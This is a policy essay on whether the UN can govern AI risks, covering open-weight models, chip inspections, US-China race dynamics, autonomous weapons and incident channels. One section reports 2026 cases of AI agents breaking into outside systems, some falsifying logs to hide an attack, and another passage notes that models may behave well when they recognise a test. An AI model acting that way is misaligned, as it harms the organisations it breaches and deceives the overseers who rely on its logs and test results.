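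Russia's representative said that states should decide at the national level how to keep AI under human control, and that talks should be intergovernmental and proceed by consensus (尚 and 谭, 2026, *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对*). A consensus rule would let any participant, including Russia, block a proposal.

Michael Kratsios repeated the US rejection of any global regulator. According to MeriTalk's *White House Brings Trump's 'Superintelligence' Push to UN Security Council*, he said elected American representatives would make rules for Americans and told other governments, "You should do the same for your people." He also said the United States was testing new models with leading developers and had clarified which existing law-enforcement tools it could apply to harmful uses of AI.

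The Trump administration says it won't accept global governance of AI. The structure of resolution 1540 fits this position better than it first appears, because each state writes and enforces its own laws. President George W. Bush proposed the resolution in 2003, when his administration was also wary of international controls. But a binding Security Council order on AI would still be a form of global governance.

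Biological weapons may be an exception. In September 2025 President Trump told the General Assembly that the United States would lead an effort to enforce the Biological Weapons Convention with an AI verification system. If his administration still supports that idea, it could back a rule about pathogens without accepting a general authority over AI.

The closest practical step since Amodei's speech is a narrow US-China agreement on AI incidents, which the Center on International Cooperation described in October. It resembles his notification system, but it covers only two countries and doesn't require either to secure its models. As of early December, no government was publicly known to have proposed the ban in the Council.

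### Open-weight models

Open-weight models pose the hardest technical problem because anyone can copy them and their developers can't recall them. Users can retrain them to remove their safeguards, and screening by the developer no longer helps.

Open-weight models are also only months behind the best closed models. Epoch AI, a research organisation, estimated in October 2025 that the average gap was about three months, while the *International AI Safety Report 2026* put it at less than a year. In September 2026 Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 scored 58 points, the highest score on an index of general ability compiled by Artificial Analysis, a company that compares models. Xiaomi said its open-weight MiMo-V2.6-Pro scored 46. The difference in points can't be converted directly into months, and the gap in dangerous biological knowledge could be larger or smaller than the gap in general ability.

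If a closed model first gives serious help with a weapon in January and an open model can do the same in July, rules that cover only closed models would delay wider access by six months. Governments could use that time to improve DNA screening and disease monitoring, but they could not rely on secrecy after July.

States could also require tests before a developer publishes a model's parameters, and stop the release if the model crosses the agreed threshold. Such a rule would still allow the release of most open models. It would need China's support, because Chinese companies make many of the best open models.

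Developers may be able to make open models less dangerous before releasing them. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien and colleagues removed texts about dangerous biology from a model's training data without noticeably reducing its general ability. The model remained poor at the subject even after they retrained it on 300 million tokens (words or parts of words) of relevant material, but it could still use dangerous information supplied in a question. Filtering training data is a useful obstacle and should work best alongside controls on biological materials.

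Clément Delangue of Hugging Face told the Council that the biggest risk was an "asymmetry of powerful AI", including between attackers and defenders, according to dpa-AFX (2026). He is right that defenders need good tools, which is a strong argument for open models that help find software flaws. It is a weaker argument for publishing a model that can guide someone through making a pathogen, because defenders can't distribute a vaccine as quickly as a software update.

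### Software crosses borders unseen

Export controls modelled on resolution 1540 would do little once someone had stolen or published an AI model. Customs officers can find machine parts in a shipping container, but the parameters of a large model fit on a portable drive, and a thief can send them over the internet without going through customs.

To prevent a model from being stolen or leaked, governments can require developers to limit which employees can copy it, watch for unusually large data transfers and let outside experts test their security. These measures would be expensive, but only a few companies would need the strictest version.

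Governments can also control the later stages of an attack. A would-be bioterrorist still needs materials, equipment and somewhere to work, which governments can detect more easily than a computer file. An agreement about AI should therefore include checks on DNA orders, even though DNA suppliers may never use the AI model. Computer attacks have no equivalent physical stage, so similar checks would offer much less protection against hackers.

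### States that sponsor or shelter armed groups

Some governments arm or shelter groups that attack their rivals. They could agree to a rule against this, report to the UN that they comply, and continue helping these groups in secret. Resolution 1540 forbids states from supporting non-state actors that seek weapons of mass destruction, but the committee overseeing it can't search a government's laboratories.

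Even so, a sponsor has good reasons to keep a contagious weapon from a group it supports. The disease could spread to the sponsor's own people, the group could turn against the sponsor, and other states might retaliate if they traced the attack. These reasons are weaker for chemical weapons, which don't spread from person to person, and weaker still for cyberattacks.

The rule would therefore work better against carelessness than against deliberate support. It could still make secret support riskier, because officials, companies and banks in the sponsoring state would have to break national law, and other governments could point to a clear duty that the state had violated. Inspections could do more but would require much more intrusive powers.

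### Would poorer states see the rule as denial?

Many governments suspect that rich countries use security as an excuse to keep technology from them. In the August 2025 debate on resolution 1540, Pakistan's representative warned against turning export controls into "exclusive clubs". India raised technology denial alongside terrorism in November 2026, according to ETV Bharat. At the same debate, Fu defended every state's right to peaceful technology and opposed broadening the definition of national security, according to El Balad's *الصين*.

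That month, a General Assembly committee approved a Russian draft resolution that called for wider access to AI and warned against control by a few companies and states. CNews' *Россия добилась принятия в ООН своей резолюции о развитии ИИ* (2026) reports a divided vote, with 79 in favour, 57 against and 42 abstaining. Some governments were probably voting on Russia as much as on the text, so the count is a poor measure of how many fear being denied access. But it does suggest that a resolution calling for wider access can attract many votes.

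A narrow rule would not restrict most AI, including the systems that poor countries want for schools, farms and clinics. Its drafters could state this in the rule and require companies to judge scientists by the same standards wherever they work. If a company refused access to a biologist in Dhaka, the biologist would get a reason and could appeal. Pakistan has proposed a UN working group to examine cases in which countries are denied technology, and a similar group could publish how many refusals each country receives.

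The duties should also match what each country has. The United States would need expert teams to check the security of frontier models. A small state with no AI developer or DNA supplier might need only rules for its few biological laboratories, a short law against private weapons, and one official to answer questions from abroad.

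## Can the UN limit what states and companies do with AI?

Bans on private biological weapons restrain people whom no government wants armed. Limits on frontier models or autonomous weapons would restrain governments themselves, along with companies that bring them tax revenue and military strength. Each government would have to give up something it values, worry that its rivals were cheating, and enforce the rule against its own interests. No authority can enforce limits on the United States or China the way police can enforce the law against a smuggler.

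### Two ways to describe the AI race

Suppose the United States and China each choose between holding back on dangerous AI and racing ahead. Each cell in the tables below shows the result for the United States first and China second. Higher numbers are better, and all of them are illustrative.

In a prisoner's dilemma, each country gains by racing, whatever the other does:

| | China holds back | China races |
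|---|---|---|
| **US holds back** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **US races** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

Both countries race and each get a payoff of 2, although both would prefer the 3 they could get by holding back together. Trust doesn't solve the problem, because even if the United States were certain that China would hold back, it would get 4 by racing and only 3 by holding back too.

In an assurance game, each country likes joint restraint best and races only because it fears that the other will:

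| | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **US holds back** | 4, 4 | 1, 3 |
| **US races** | 3, 1 | 2, 2 |

With these numbers, the United States does better by holding back if it thinks China is more than 50% likely to do the same. If holding back alone were disastrous, scoring −6 instead of 1, the United States would need to be about 89% sure that China would hold back too. Inspections could give it that confidence.

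Inspections alone can't solve a prisoner's dilemma, because a country that knows its partner is complying still gains by cheating. Countries also need penalties or rewards. If sanctions reduced a lone violator's payoff by two points, racing alone would score 2 instead of 4, which is worse than joint restraint. The prisoner's dilemma would then become an assurance game.

### Which game fits frontier AI?

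A government that expects AI to bring lasting military and economic dominance will see a prisoner's dilemma, because its best outcome is to race while its rival waits. President Trump told the General Assembly in September 2026 that the United States was ahead of China "by a lot" and would stay ahead, according to The Times of Israel.

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2016) models such a contest, in which teams can move faster by neglecting safety. In the model, the danger grows with the number of teams and with how much they know about one another's progress, since a team that knows it is slightly behind has more reason to cut corners. Governments that want openness should therefore be careful about what they disclose, because proof that a rival is keeping its promises can reduce the pressure to race, while news of its latest breakthrough may increase it.

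Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that a race to superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) is an assurance game. If such a system would give its owner a decisive military advantage, a rival might attack before it was finished. The owner might also lose control of it. Winning could therefore be worse than agreeing not to race.

The two sides disagree mainly about how likely the winner is to lose control, and how bad that would be. The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control* reports that Evan Hubinger, who works on safety at Anthropic, puts the chance that AI will wipe out humanity by the end of the decade at more than 10%. This is one person's judgment. Suppose the chance of disaster is 10%, racing alone scores 4 if the winner keeps control, and joint restraint scores 3. If a disaster scores 0, racing averages 3.6 and is better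 than restraint. If a disaster scores −10, racing averages 2.6 and restraint is better.

Both governments have to see the danger this way. If American leaders believe they can control whatever their companies build, they will race, and China's best response in either game is to race too.

The competition to build better models is probably a prisoner's dilemma, because a company that slows down loses customers at once. A limit that covers only AI agents their own developers cannot stop looks more like an assurance game, since neither the US nor the Chinese government has much use for such agents. Xi Jinping said in Washington in September that AI should always be "under human control", according to Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026).

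### When AI agents broke into outside systems

Loss of control became a less theoretical subject in 2026, when several companies disclosed that their agents had entered other organisations' computers without permission.

- **OpenAI:** METR investigated the July attack on Hugging Face and found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack. Some tried to hide it by falsifying logs, according to VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*.
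- **Anthropic:** Its Claude models broke into three companies' systems during tests, after a configuration error gave them internet access, according to CNA's *Singapore backs international call for greater frontier AI safeguards*.
- **Meta:** It also reported that a model had hacked another organisation during testing, according to The Straits Times.

Australia later said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal, VOA reported.

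None of these cases shows an AI system permanently escaping human control. METR concluded that the agents that attacked Hugging Face were mainly trying to learn how their test was scored, and ordinary security checks should catch an error like Anthropic's. Most of what outsiders know comes from companies that chose to disclose it, so the real number of incidents could be higher.

The Australian case matters most for the UN because an American company's software entered a foreign government's system, apparently without any government intending it. If the two states were hostile, the victim could easily mistake such an accident for an attack. National regulators can punish a careless company at home, but governments need to agree on when to warn each other and what to say.

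### The call for red lines

In September 2025, during the UN General Assembly, more than 200 scientists, former politicians and other prominent people asked governments to agree by the end of 2026 on "red lines" for AI, which are bans on uses or behaviours too dangerous to allow under any circumstances. They wanted the bans to be in operation by the same deadline, with "robust enforcement mechanisms". By July 2026 their appeal, the Global Call for AI Red Lines, had more than 300 prominent supporters, including Bengio, Ressa and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki.

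The statement itself contains no specific red lines, as Transformer's *Nobel laureates and AI developers call for ‘red lines’ on AI* pointed out. That made it easier to sign but left the hardest work to governments. The campaign offers examples without endorsing them, and three show how much the difficulty varies:

- **No AI control over nuclear launches.** The American and Chinese presidents agreed in 2024 that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. This costs them little because neither wants to hand over such a decision, but neither can check the other's command system.
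- **No AI that copies or significantly improves itself without human authorisation.** Developers already use AI to write code for their next models, so governments would have to decide what counts as significant. A company could also comply by having an employee approve everything.
- **No AI that people cannot shut down at once if they lose control.** Inspectors could partly test this by ordering a developer to stop a thousand running agents and timing the result. But the drill would not find copies that an agent had already hidden elsewhere.

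The campaign suggested that the UN's Scientific Panel write a brief on possible red lines, that the Global Dialogue help define them, and that governments begin moving towards treaty negotiations by the end of 2026. Instead, the Panel's first brief dealt with the OpenAI incidents, and the Co-Chairs in Geneva did not include red lines among their four areas of convergence.

Two later statements by governments came closer to setting limits. In the September call led by Norway and Finland, governments asked UN members to explore an institution that would convene states when models cross agreed capability thresholds. But they set no thresholds and created no agency, as Hindustan Times noted in *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026). The United States and China did not sign the call.

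The other statement came from a meeting that French President Emmanuel Macron held on 9 November. According to the Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026), the first signatories included six governments (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway) and ten companies, among them Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. Google, Meta and xAI were not on the list.

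ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas* (2026) reports that developers promised to let qualified outsiders evaluate their systems and to build in ways to shut them down. These promises are more useful than a general commitment to safety because somebody can check whether a company has kept them. However, Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) reports that the French announcement included no timetable or penalties.

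No binding agreement on red lines had emerged by early December. Transformer had predicted in 2025 that American opposition would make one unlikely. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent took part in the Paris meeting, but his government was not among the first signatories.

### How nuclear inspections work

Norwegian Prime Minister Jonas Gahr Støre compared the institution he wants to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), according to News' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026). The IAEA is part of the wider UN system and checks that countries are not diverting nuclear material from power stations and laboratories to weapons.

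A country first declares what nuclear material it has and where it keeps it. Inspectors then compare the records with what they find by counting fuel rods, weighing containers and taking measurements. Between visits they rely on seals and cameras. They know roughly how large a loss they must detect, because the agency treats 8 kilograms of plutonium as enough for a first bomb. The agency aims to detect a loss of that size within about a month if the plutonium is in a form the country could use quickly.

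Iraq showed that this system could miss undeclared work. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors discovered a secret weapons programme there, part of it at a site where they had been checking declared material for years. Governments responded in 1997 with the Additional Protocol, an agreement that lets inspectors visit more places and take samples to look for undeclared work. Each country decides whether to accept it.

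If a country breaks the rules, the IAEA's board can report it to the Security Council. The inspectors themselves cannot impose penalties.

### What an AI agency could count

An AI agency could begin with the specialised chips that developers need to train frontier models. These chips have serial numbers. A large data centre holds many thousands of them and uses so much electricity that it is hard to hide. Outside China, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes nearly all the most advanced AI chips, so its sales records could help inspectors find the buyers.

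Inspectors would also need to know what the chips were being used for. Shavit (2023), in *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?*, proposed that each chip occasionally save a snapshot of the model it was training. The developer would keep records of its training runs, and inspectors would check whether snapshots from a sample of chips matched those records.

The sample could be quite small. Suppose a country declares a million chips and secretly uses 1% of them for a banned training run. If inspectors check 300 chips at random, and any chip used in the run reveals it, they have a 95% chance of finding at least one. But if the country hides those chips instead of declaring them, inspectors can't find them by checking any number of declared chips, which is the problem the IAEA had in Iraq.

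Smuggling shows that hidden chips are a realistic worry. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (Grunewald and Fist, 2025) estimated that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024. The range is wide because nobody keeps a reliable register of the chips. China also makes its own AI chips, so a complete count would require access to Chinese factories.

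A limit based on computing power would become ineffective unless governments kept lowering it. Ho and colleagues (2024) estimated in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* that the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months. At that rate, a developer could match today's performance in two years with an eighth of the computing power.

A model's behaviour is much harder to inspect than the chips that trained it. A model is a file that somebody can copy or alter after the inspectors leave. It may behave well in a test because it recognises the test, and testers cannot try every instruction a user might give it. Counting chips would not have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, since OpenAI was using computers it was entitled to use. An agency concerned with loss of control would have to check how companies isolate their agents, who can stop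 those agents, and whether staff report failures. Inspectors could verify these practices, but good practices do not guarantee that a model is safe.

Choosing whom to inspect would be harder still. The IAEA mostly inspects countries that have promised not to have nuclear weapons, but the five recognised nuclear powers decide which of their civilian sites to open to it. An AI agency with the same rules could inspect a data centre in Kenya but would need US permission to inspect one in Virginia, where the risk is greater.

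Rival powers have sometimes accepted inspections of their weapons. Under New START, a treaty that took effect in 2011, the United States and Russia could each inspect the other's nuclear forces up to 18 times a year. Russia suspended its participation in 2023. The two countries had negotiated the treaty directly, without the UN, and an AI version would probably have to start the same way.

### Autonomous weapons: twelve years of talks

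The UN has tried to limit powerful states in the talks on autonomous weapons. An autonomous weapon selects and attacks a target without a person approving the strike, according to *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (News, 2026). A drone that waits for its operator to approve the target is therefore not autonomous.

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with separate rules on mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. They set up a formal group of experts that first met in 2017, and in 2019 they agreed on eleven non-binding guiding principles. The treaty has 128 member states, and any one of them can block a decision.

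The General Assembly votes by majority, and most governments there want rules. It adopted its first resolution on autonomous weapons in December 2023 by 152 votes to 4, and another a year later by 166 to 3. In 2025 the Assembly's disarmament committee backed another by 156 to 5, and the United States and Russia voted against it. In October 2026, 163 states supported a call in the same committee to negotiate an instrument, according to the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), quoted in *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (News, 2026).

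These votes did not decide the outcome of the treaty's review conference in Geneva the following month. Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed formal negotiations on a binding agreement. About 100 countries wanted binding rules soon, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the plan, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*.

 

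The conference ended on 21 November with a compromise that gives a group of experts two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding. This is a small advance, because governments have moved from discussing possible rules to drafting them, but the same countries can block the result in 2028. Guterres had wanted a binding treaty by the end of 2026, and Brazil's ambassador said that "technology is moving faster than diplomacy", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026).

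States face a prisoner's dilemma over autonomous weapons. A drone that chooses its own targets can keep fighting when the enemy jams its radio link, so an army that gives up such drones may lose to one that keeps them. Inspections are also difficult, because drones that look identical can run different software, and an update could remove the need for human approval overnight.

Governments do share an interest in keeping autonomous weapons from armed groups and criminals. The UN human rights office warned before the conference that these groups could increasingly obtain autonomous weapons that target people unless states prohibit them. A state that fears such attacks has a reason to limit its own weapons, since these groups often steal, buy or copy what armies use.

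Supporters of a treaty could avoid the consensus rule. In 2013 Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked the Arms Trade Treaty at a UN conference that required consensus, but the General Assembly adopted it by a large majority within days. Governments went outside the UN to negotiate the 1997 treaty banning anti-personnel mines. The United States, Russia and China never joined it, and Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states decided in 2025 to leave because they feared Russia. A treaty without the main military powers can change what many countries do, but members may leave if they face a dangerous neighbour that hasn't joined.

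### What the veto changes

The veto does not explain why governments have no treaty on frontier AI or autonomous weapons. It applies only in the Security Council, and a country that dislikes a treaty can refuse to join.

The veto matters more once a state breaks a rule. In 2006, after the IAEA's board reported Iran over its nuclear programme, the Council was able to impose sanctions because none of the five permanent members vetoed them. In 2024 Russia vetoed the renewal of the expert panel that monitored sanctions on North Korea, and the panel closed. If an AI agency reported the United States or China, that country could veto any Council penalty against itself.

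The Council therefore can't impose the penalty that would turn a prisoner's dilemma into an assurance game for those two countries. Governments could instead write penalties into a treaty, as they did with the Montreal Protocol's trade restrictions. For example, members could refuse to buy AI services from companies that had not passed an agreed inspection. This wouldn't require a Council vote, but the members' combined market would have to be large enough for the threat to influence companies.

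### The US–China channel

On 25 September 2026, after Trump and Xi met in Washington, the White House announced a regular dialogue on AI and a separate channel for communicating about incidents. The Americans wrote "Super Intelligence", Trump's preferred term, where the Chinese wrote "AI", according to ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026).

InfoCom, a Greek technology publication, reported that the announcement did not say when the channel would open, which incidents would justify using it or what each side would disclose. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, told VOA that both governments would first need domestic rules requiring companies to report serious incidents, and would then have to agree on a threshold for warning each other. He thought an agent gaining unauthorised access to systems in either country was a likely trigger. Kyle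 Chan of Brookings gave the example of an accidental AI attack that shuts down a hospital.

In November, Bessent said the US-China dialogue had begun and that the two countries were establishing the channel. He also expected them to share good practice on testing advanced models before release, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) by Sputnik, a Russian state outlet. He announced no limit on what either country could build.

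Direct talks suit this task better than the UN. Two governments can protect secrets more easily than 193, and an official can warn one counterpart within minutes, while the UN's Global Dialogue meets once a year. Chatham House's *Can the UN’s new AI governance efforts weather the AI race?* (2025) doubted that traditional international institutions could respond well to a sudden AI crisis.

But a warning system does not limit what states do with AI. The hotline that the United States and the Soviet Union set up in 1963 helped them avoid misunderstandings while both continued to build nuclear weapons. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations thinks the modest results of the September summit may be close to the most the current relationship allows, VOA reported. The channel also excludes other countries. If an American agent broke into another Australian health system, the announced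 arrangement would not require the United States to tell Australia.

### Could the UN widen a deal between the two powers?

The history of nuclear weapons offers some hope that the UN can help limit AI. In August 1967 the United States and the Soviet Union presented identical drafts of a treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons to a disarmament committee of 18 countries. Other governments won changes, including stronger language on peaceful nuclear technology and disarmament. The General Assembly endorsed the text in June 1968, and about 190 countries eventually joined. The two powers made the agreement possible, and the UN helped make it acceptable to most countries.

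The UN could similarly extend a US-China channel for AI incidents to other countries at little cost. It already runs a directory, opened in 2024, of officials whom governments can contact about serious cyber incidents. If the United States and China agreed on what counts as a serious AI incident, other governments could adopt the definition and add AI contacts to the directory. The two countries could keep their most sensitive exchanges private and still warn a third country when an AI agent entered its systems.

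Extending an actual limit to more countries would be much harder. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty let five countries keep their weapons while the others promised not to acquire any, and India, Pakistan and Israel never joined. An AI treaty that protected an American and Chinese lead would meet the same resentment. Other countries would want something in return, such as access to safe models or a say in the inspections. The Trump administration might also accept a deal with Beijing precisely because it avoids the global control that Trump rejects.

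There is also no limit yet that the UN could extend to other countries. The United States and China have agreed to talk and to warn each other, but they have not yet settled what a warning should cover. If they settle this before the Global Dialogue meets in New York in May 2027, its Co-Chairs will have a definition to present to the other 191 UN members.

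## Do the three roles help or hinder one another?

Even a small rule can require all three of the UN's roles. If governments agreed to report serious AI incidents to each other, scientists would have to describe what counts as serious, governments would have to accept the duty to report, and each country would need people able to recognise an incident. But the roles can also hinder one another. Scientists may become less trusted if they take part in a political bargain, and technology that governments share can help someone make a weapon.

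### Can scientists help set a limit and stay independent?

Many proposed limits on AI need a threshold of ability above which a developer must add safeguards or delay a release, but governments have no agreed way to set one. Ambassadors, experts and companies that met in New York in February 2026 called the lack of shared safety thresholds and evaluation methods a major gap, according to the United Nations Foundation's *Multilateral AI Diplomacy* (2026).

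Camelli and de Mooij (2026), in *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, want the Scientific Panel to help fill this gap by working with national regulators to write a common framework for testing frontier models, with shared risk categories and rules on what developers must disclose. They describe the Panel as a body that defines testing methods and recommends benchmarks, which goes beyond its mandate to analyse existing research.

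The Panel could still help a lot within its mandate, because only part of setting a threshold is political. Suppose governments want strict safeguards on any model that can answer at least half of hard questions about laboratory work. A model whose true rate is 55% would score below 50% in about 13% of tests with 100 independent questions, but in fewer than one in a thousand tests with 1,000 questions. Scientists can explain how reliable a test is and what people could do with a model at each level of ability. Governments have to decide how many dangerous models they are willing to miss and how many harmless ones they are willing to delay.

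When an assessment has consequences, people try to influence its result. Global Observatory's *Four Ways the International Scientific Panel on AI Should Approach AI Risk* describes how the UN helps assess hunger on a five-level scale, where crossing a threshold can trigger aid. In December 2024, Sudan's government suspended its participation in that system just before a report of famine in several parts of the country, even though a famine finding doesn't legally oblige anyone to act. AI scientists might face even more pressure, because a finding that a model had crossed a risk threshold could cost its developer billions of dollars.

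Keeping scientists away from the decision has a drawback too. In Europe, an independent scientific council advises on how much fish boats can safely catch, and ministers then set the quotas. For years the ministers often allowed larger catches than the scientists had advised, so the independent advice didn't prevent overfishing.

For AI, the Panel could publish evidence on what tests can show, government AI institutes could write and run the tests, and governments could choose the threshold and defend their choice in public. The Panel would also need stronger conflict-of-interest rules before anyone attached legal duties to its findings.

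### Nuclear technology in exchange for restraint

States may accept a limit more readily if they get useful technology in return. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, is the best-known example of this exchange. Members without nuclear weapons accept inspections and promise not to acquire such weapons. All members promise to share peaceful nuclear technology as fully as possible and to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament.

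Under this arrangement the IAEA helps countries use nuclear techniques to treat cancer, breed crops and manage water. Other countries sell reactors and fuel, usually on condition that the buyer accepts inspections. A country that depends on imported fuel could lose its supply if it breaks the treaty.

In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s. Nine have them today, and South Africa dismantled its weapons before it joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1991. It is hard to know how much the treaty's offer of civilian nuclear technology limited the spread of weapons, since alliances, cost and fear of an arms race with neighbours also held countries back.

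Sometimes the peaceful help made weapons easier to build. India's first nuclear test, in 1974, used plutonium from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. India had never joined the treaty, so the test didn't violate it. The political scientist Matthew Fuhrmann found in 2009 that countries with peaceful nuclear cooperation agreements were more likely to start weapons programmes, especially if they also faced military threats. This may be partly because governments already interested in a bomb look for such agreements.

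A member of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty can also take the benefits and then leave with only three months' notice. North Korea joined in 1985, announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a nuclear weapon in 2006.

After India's test, the main exporters formed the Nuclear Suppliers Group to restrict sales of sensitive equipment. Many developing countries thought the exporters were taking back part of what the treaty had promised. In 2008 the group allowed nuclear trade with India, which had kept its weapons and stayed outside the treaty, so India got much of the treaty's benefit without accepting its main limit.

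The disarmament promise has also disappointed countries without nuclear weapons, since the nine nuclear powers still have roughly 12,000 warheads. Another complaint is that the IAEA pays for inspections mostly from compulsory dues but relies heavily on voluntary contributions for technical help, so funding is less secure for the part of the exchange that poorer countries want most.

### Sharing and control in biology

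The Biological Weapons Convention contains a similar tension. Article III forbids members to help anyone acquire biological weapons, while Article X commits them to sharing equipment, materials and knowledge for peaceful biology. The same fermentation tank can grow bacteria for a vaccine or for a weapon, so a government can cite Article III when it refuses to sell one, and the buyer can cite Article X to object.

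In 1985 exporting countries formed the informal Australia Group to coordinate their controls on ingredients for chemical weapons. In the early 1990s they added biological agents and equipment such as fermentation tanks. Iran, Cuba and other governments have argued that the biological controls violate Article X of the Biological Weapons Convention. The convention has no inspectors to check whether a buyer's laboratory is peaceful, so neither side can prove its case. Governments negotiated an inspection agreement for more than six years, until the United States rejected the draft in 2001.

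In December 2024, a working group tried to create two bodies at once, one to support cooperation in biology and one to review new science. Each would have met a demand that mattered more to some members than to others. The group needed consensus and didn't reach it, so it created neither.

An exchange over influenza has worked better. In 2007 Indonesia was withholding samples of bird flu virus from the World Health Organization because foreign companies could use them to make vaccines that Indonesians might not be able to afford. In 2011 the organisation's members agreed that countries would share samples, while companies using them would help pay for pandemic preparation and promise to provide some of their vaccines or other products in a pandemic. Countries could see directly what they would get in return for their samples.

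### What an AI agreement could offer

An exchange like the one for influenza could be a modest start for AI. A country that reported serious incidents would receive warnings about incidents elsewhere, software fixes and help from security experts. The exchange would depend on information that members shared, and few of these benefits would make an attack easier.

Reliable access to AI could be a more attractive offer. In June 2026, as Tucker and colleagues describe, a US export-control order forced Anthropic to disable two of its models worldwide for 18 days. Foreign customers lost the models even if they had broken no rule. The IAEA partly addresses this problem for nuclear power by keeping a reserve of reactor fuel in Kazakhstan for countries that can't get it from their usual suppliers. An AI agreement could promise members that keep the rules either months of notice before a supplier's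 government cuts them off or a replacement service from another country.

States without AI companies would also want a say in how the limits work. They could get training for their own inspectors and seats on the body that approves tests. Both would cost far less than a data centre and make the agreement look less like a way to protect the countries that lead in AI.

A supplier can cut off a government's online access to a model if the government breaks its promises, but it can't recall an open-weight model. Online access therefore gives states a stronger reason to comply, but it also leaves them dependent on the supplier. One compromise would be to share open models for schools and clinics and offer only online access to the strongest systems.

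Such an exchange would suit limits on biological weapons better than limits on hacking. A developer can remove advice on growing viruses from a clinic's chatbot without making it less useful to nurses. But a bank that wants to find flaws in its software needs much the same tool as a thief, so limits on hacking could make the tool less useful to the bank.

### A global report needs local evaluators

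The Scientific Panel can warn that chatbots are less safe in languages with little training data, but a health ministry in Ghana still has to find out whether a particular chatbot is safe in Twi. Its testers could use the Panel's report to decide what to test. Their results would also help the Panel, because the research it reviews comes mostly from richer countries. Participants in the United Nations Foundation meeting heard that only about 2% of AI research comes from Africa.

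In the Global Observatory, Eleonore Fournier-Tombs, who led research for the UN's earlier Advisory Body on AI, described a way to organise this. UN bodies already ask governments to assess their own risks in public health, aviation and nuclear safety, then combine the answers into a global picture. National AI institutes or ministries could send the Panel similar assessments. They would know local conditions better than the Panel's 40 members, though the quality of their work would vary and some reports would arrive late or incomplete.

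Countries with the fewest evaluators would probably send the Panel the worst reports, and the Panel already knows least about these countries. This is a good reason to train people there before asking for data.

Assessment and diffusion can also conflict, because an organisation that promotes a technology has a reason to play down its faults. The US Atomic Energy Commission both promoted nuclear power and regulated its safety until Congress split those jobs in 1974. The UN's digital office is in a similar position, because it helps governments adopt AI and also coordinates the Panel's secretariat.

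### One package or separate agreements?

Camelli and de Mooij propose combining risks, benefits and rules in one negotiated "roadmap". It would have six annexes, on testing frontier models, protecting public information, access to computing power, government use of AI, making national rules compatible, and coordinating institutions. Governments would spend 24 months on the text before sending it to the General Assembly.

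The main argument for a package is that more countries get something they want. In this invented example, positive numbers are gains and negative numbers are costs:

| | Scientific assessment | Help with using AI | Risk limit | All three together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Leading AI states** | +1 | −2 | +3 | +2 |
| **Other states** | +1 | +4 | −1 | +4 |

If governments vote on each role separately, the leading states reject the help with diffusion that they would have to pay for, and the other states reject the risk limit, so only the scientific assessment passes. Both groups gain from the full package, so they would accept all three together.

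But suppose the leading states value the limit at −2 instead of 3. The package is then worth −3 to them, so they reject it, and the assessment fails too, although both groups wanted it.

Negotiations on the law of the sea had both results. From 1973 to 1982 governments bargained over a single package, in which coastal states gained rights over resources up to 200 nautical miles from shore and naval powers secured passage through important straits. The United States accepted most of the package but refused to join the treaty because of its rules on deep-sea mining, and still has not joined.

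Camelli and de Mooij argue that work on climate change, migration and pandemics moved forward only when governments brought scattered efforts into one framework with annexes. The pandemic example is less encouraging than they suggest. The World Health Assembly adopted a pandemic agreement in May 2025, but left one of the hardest questions, how to share disease samples and the benefits from them, for a later annex that countries had to settle before they could sign the agreement.

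The UN would do better to keep scientific assessment out of any package deal. The United States opposed the appointment of the Scientific Panel's members, but the Panel could start work anyway because it didn't depend on an agreement about limits. Governments could still tie assistance to limits where the two are closely related. For example, a country might get money for laboratory security when it agrees to require checks on DNA orders. But collecting speech recordings for a farming app shouldn't have to wait for an agreement on frontier models.

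### Little cash and few people

The UN may not have the means to do all three jobs well. The General Assembly approved a regular budget of $3.45 billion for 2026, about $270 million less than in 2025, according to IISD's *UN's USD 3.45 Billion Budget for 2026 Reflects Deep Cuts*. Guterres had proposed larger cuts, of 15.1% in funding and 18.8% in posts, according to a UN budget document.

By October 2026 the Secretariat had lost 3,116 posts, according to allAfrica's *'Need for UN Has Never Been Greater,' UN Chief Says* (2026). Guterres asked for $3.3 billion for 2027, with more relocations and cuts to senior posts. Jobs across the whole UN system also fell, from 130,948 in 2024 to 120,176 in 2025, according to Tarde's *Milhões de pessoas podem perder auxílio em meio à grave crise financeira*.

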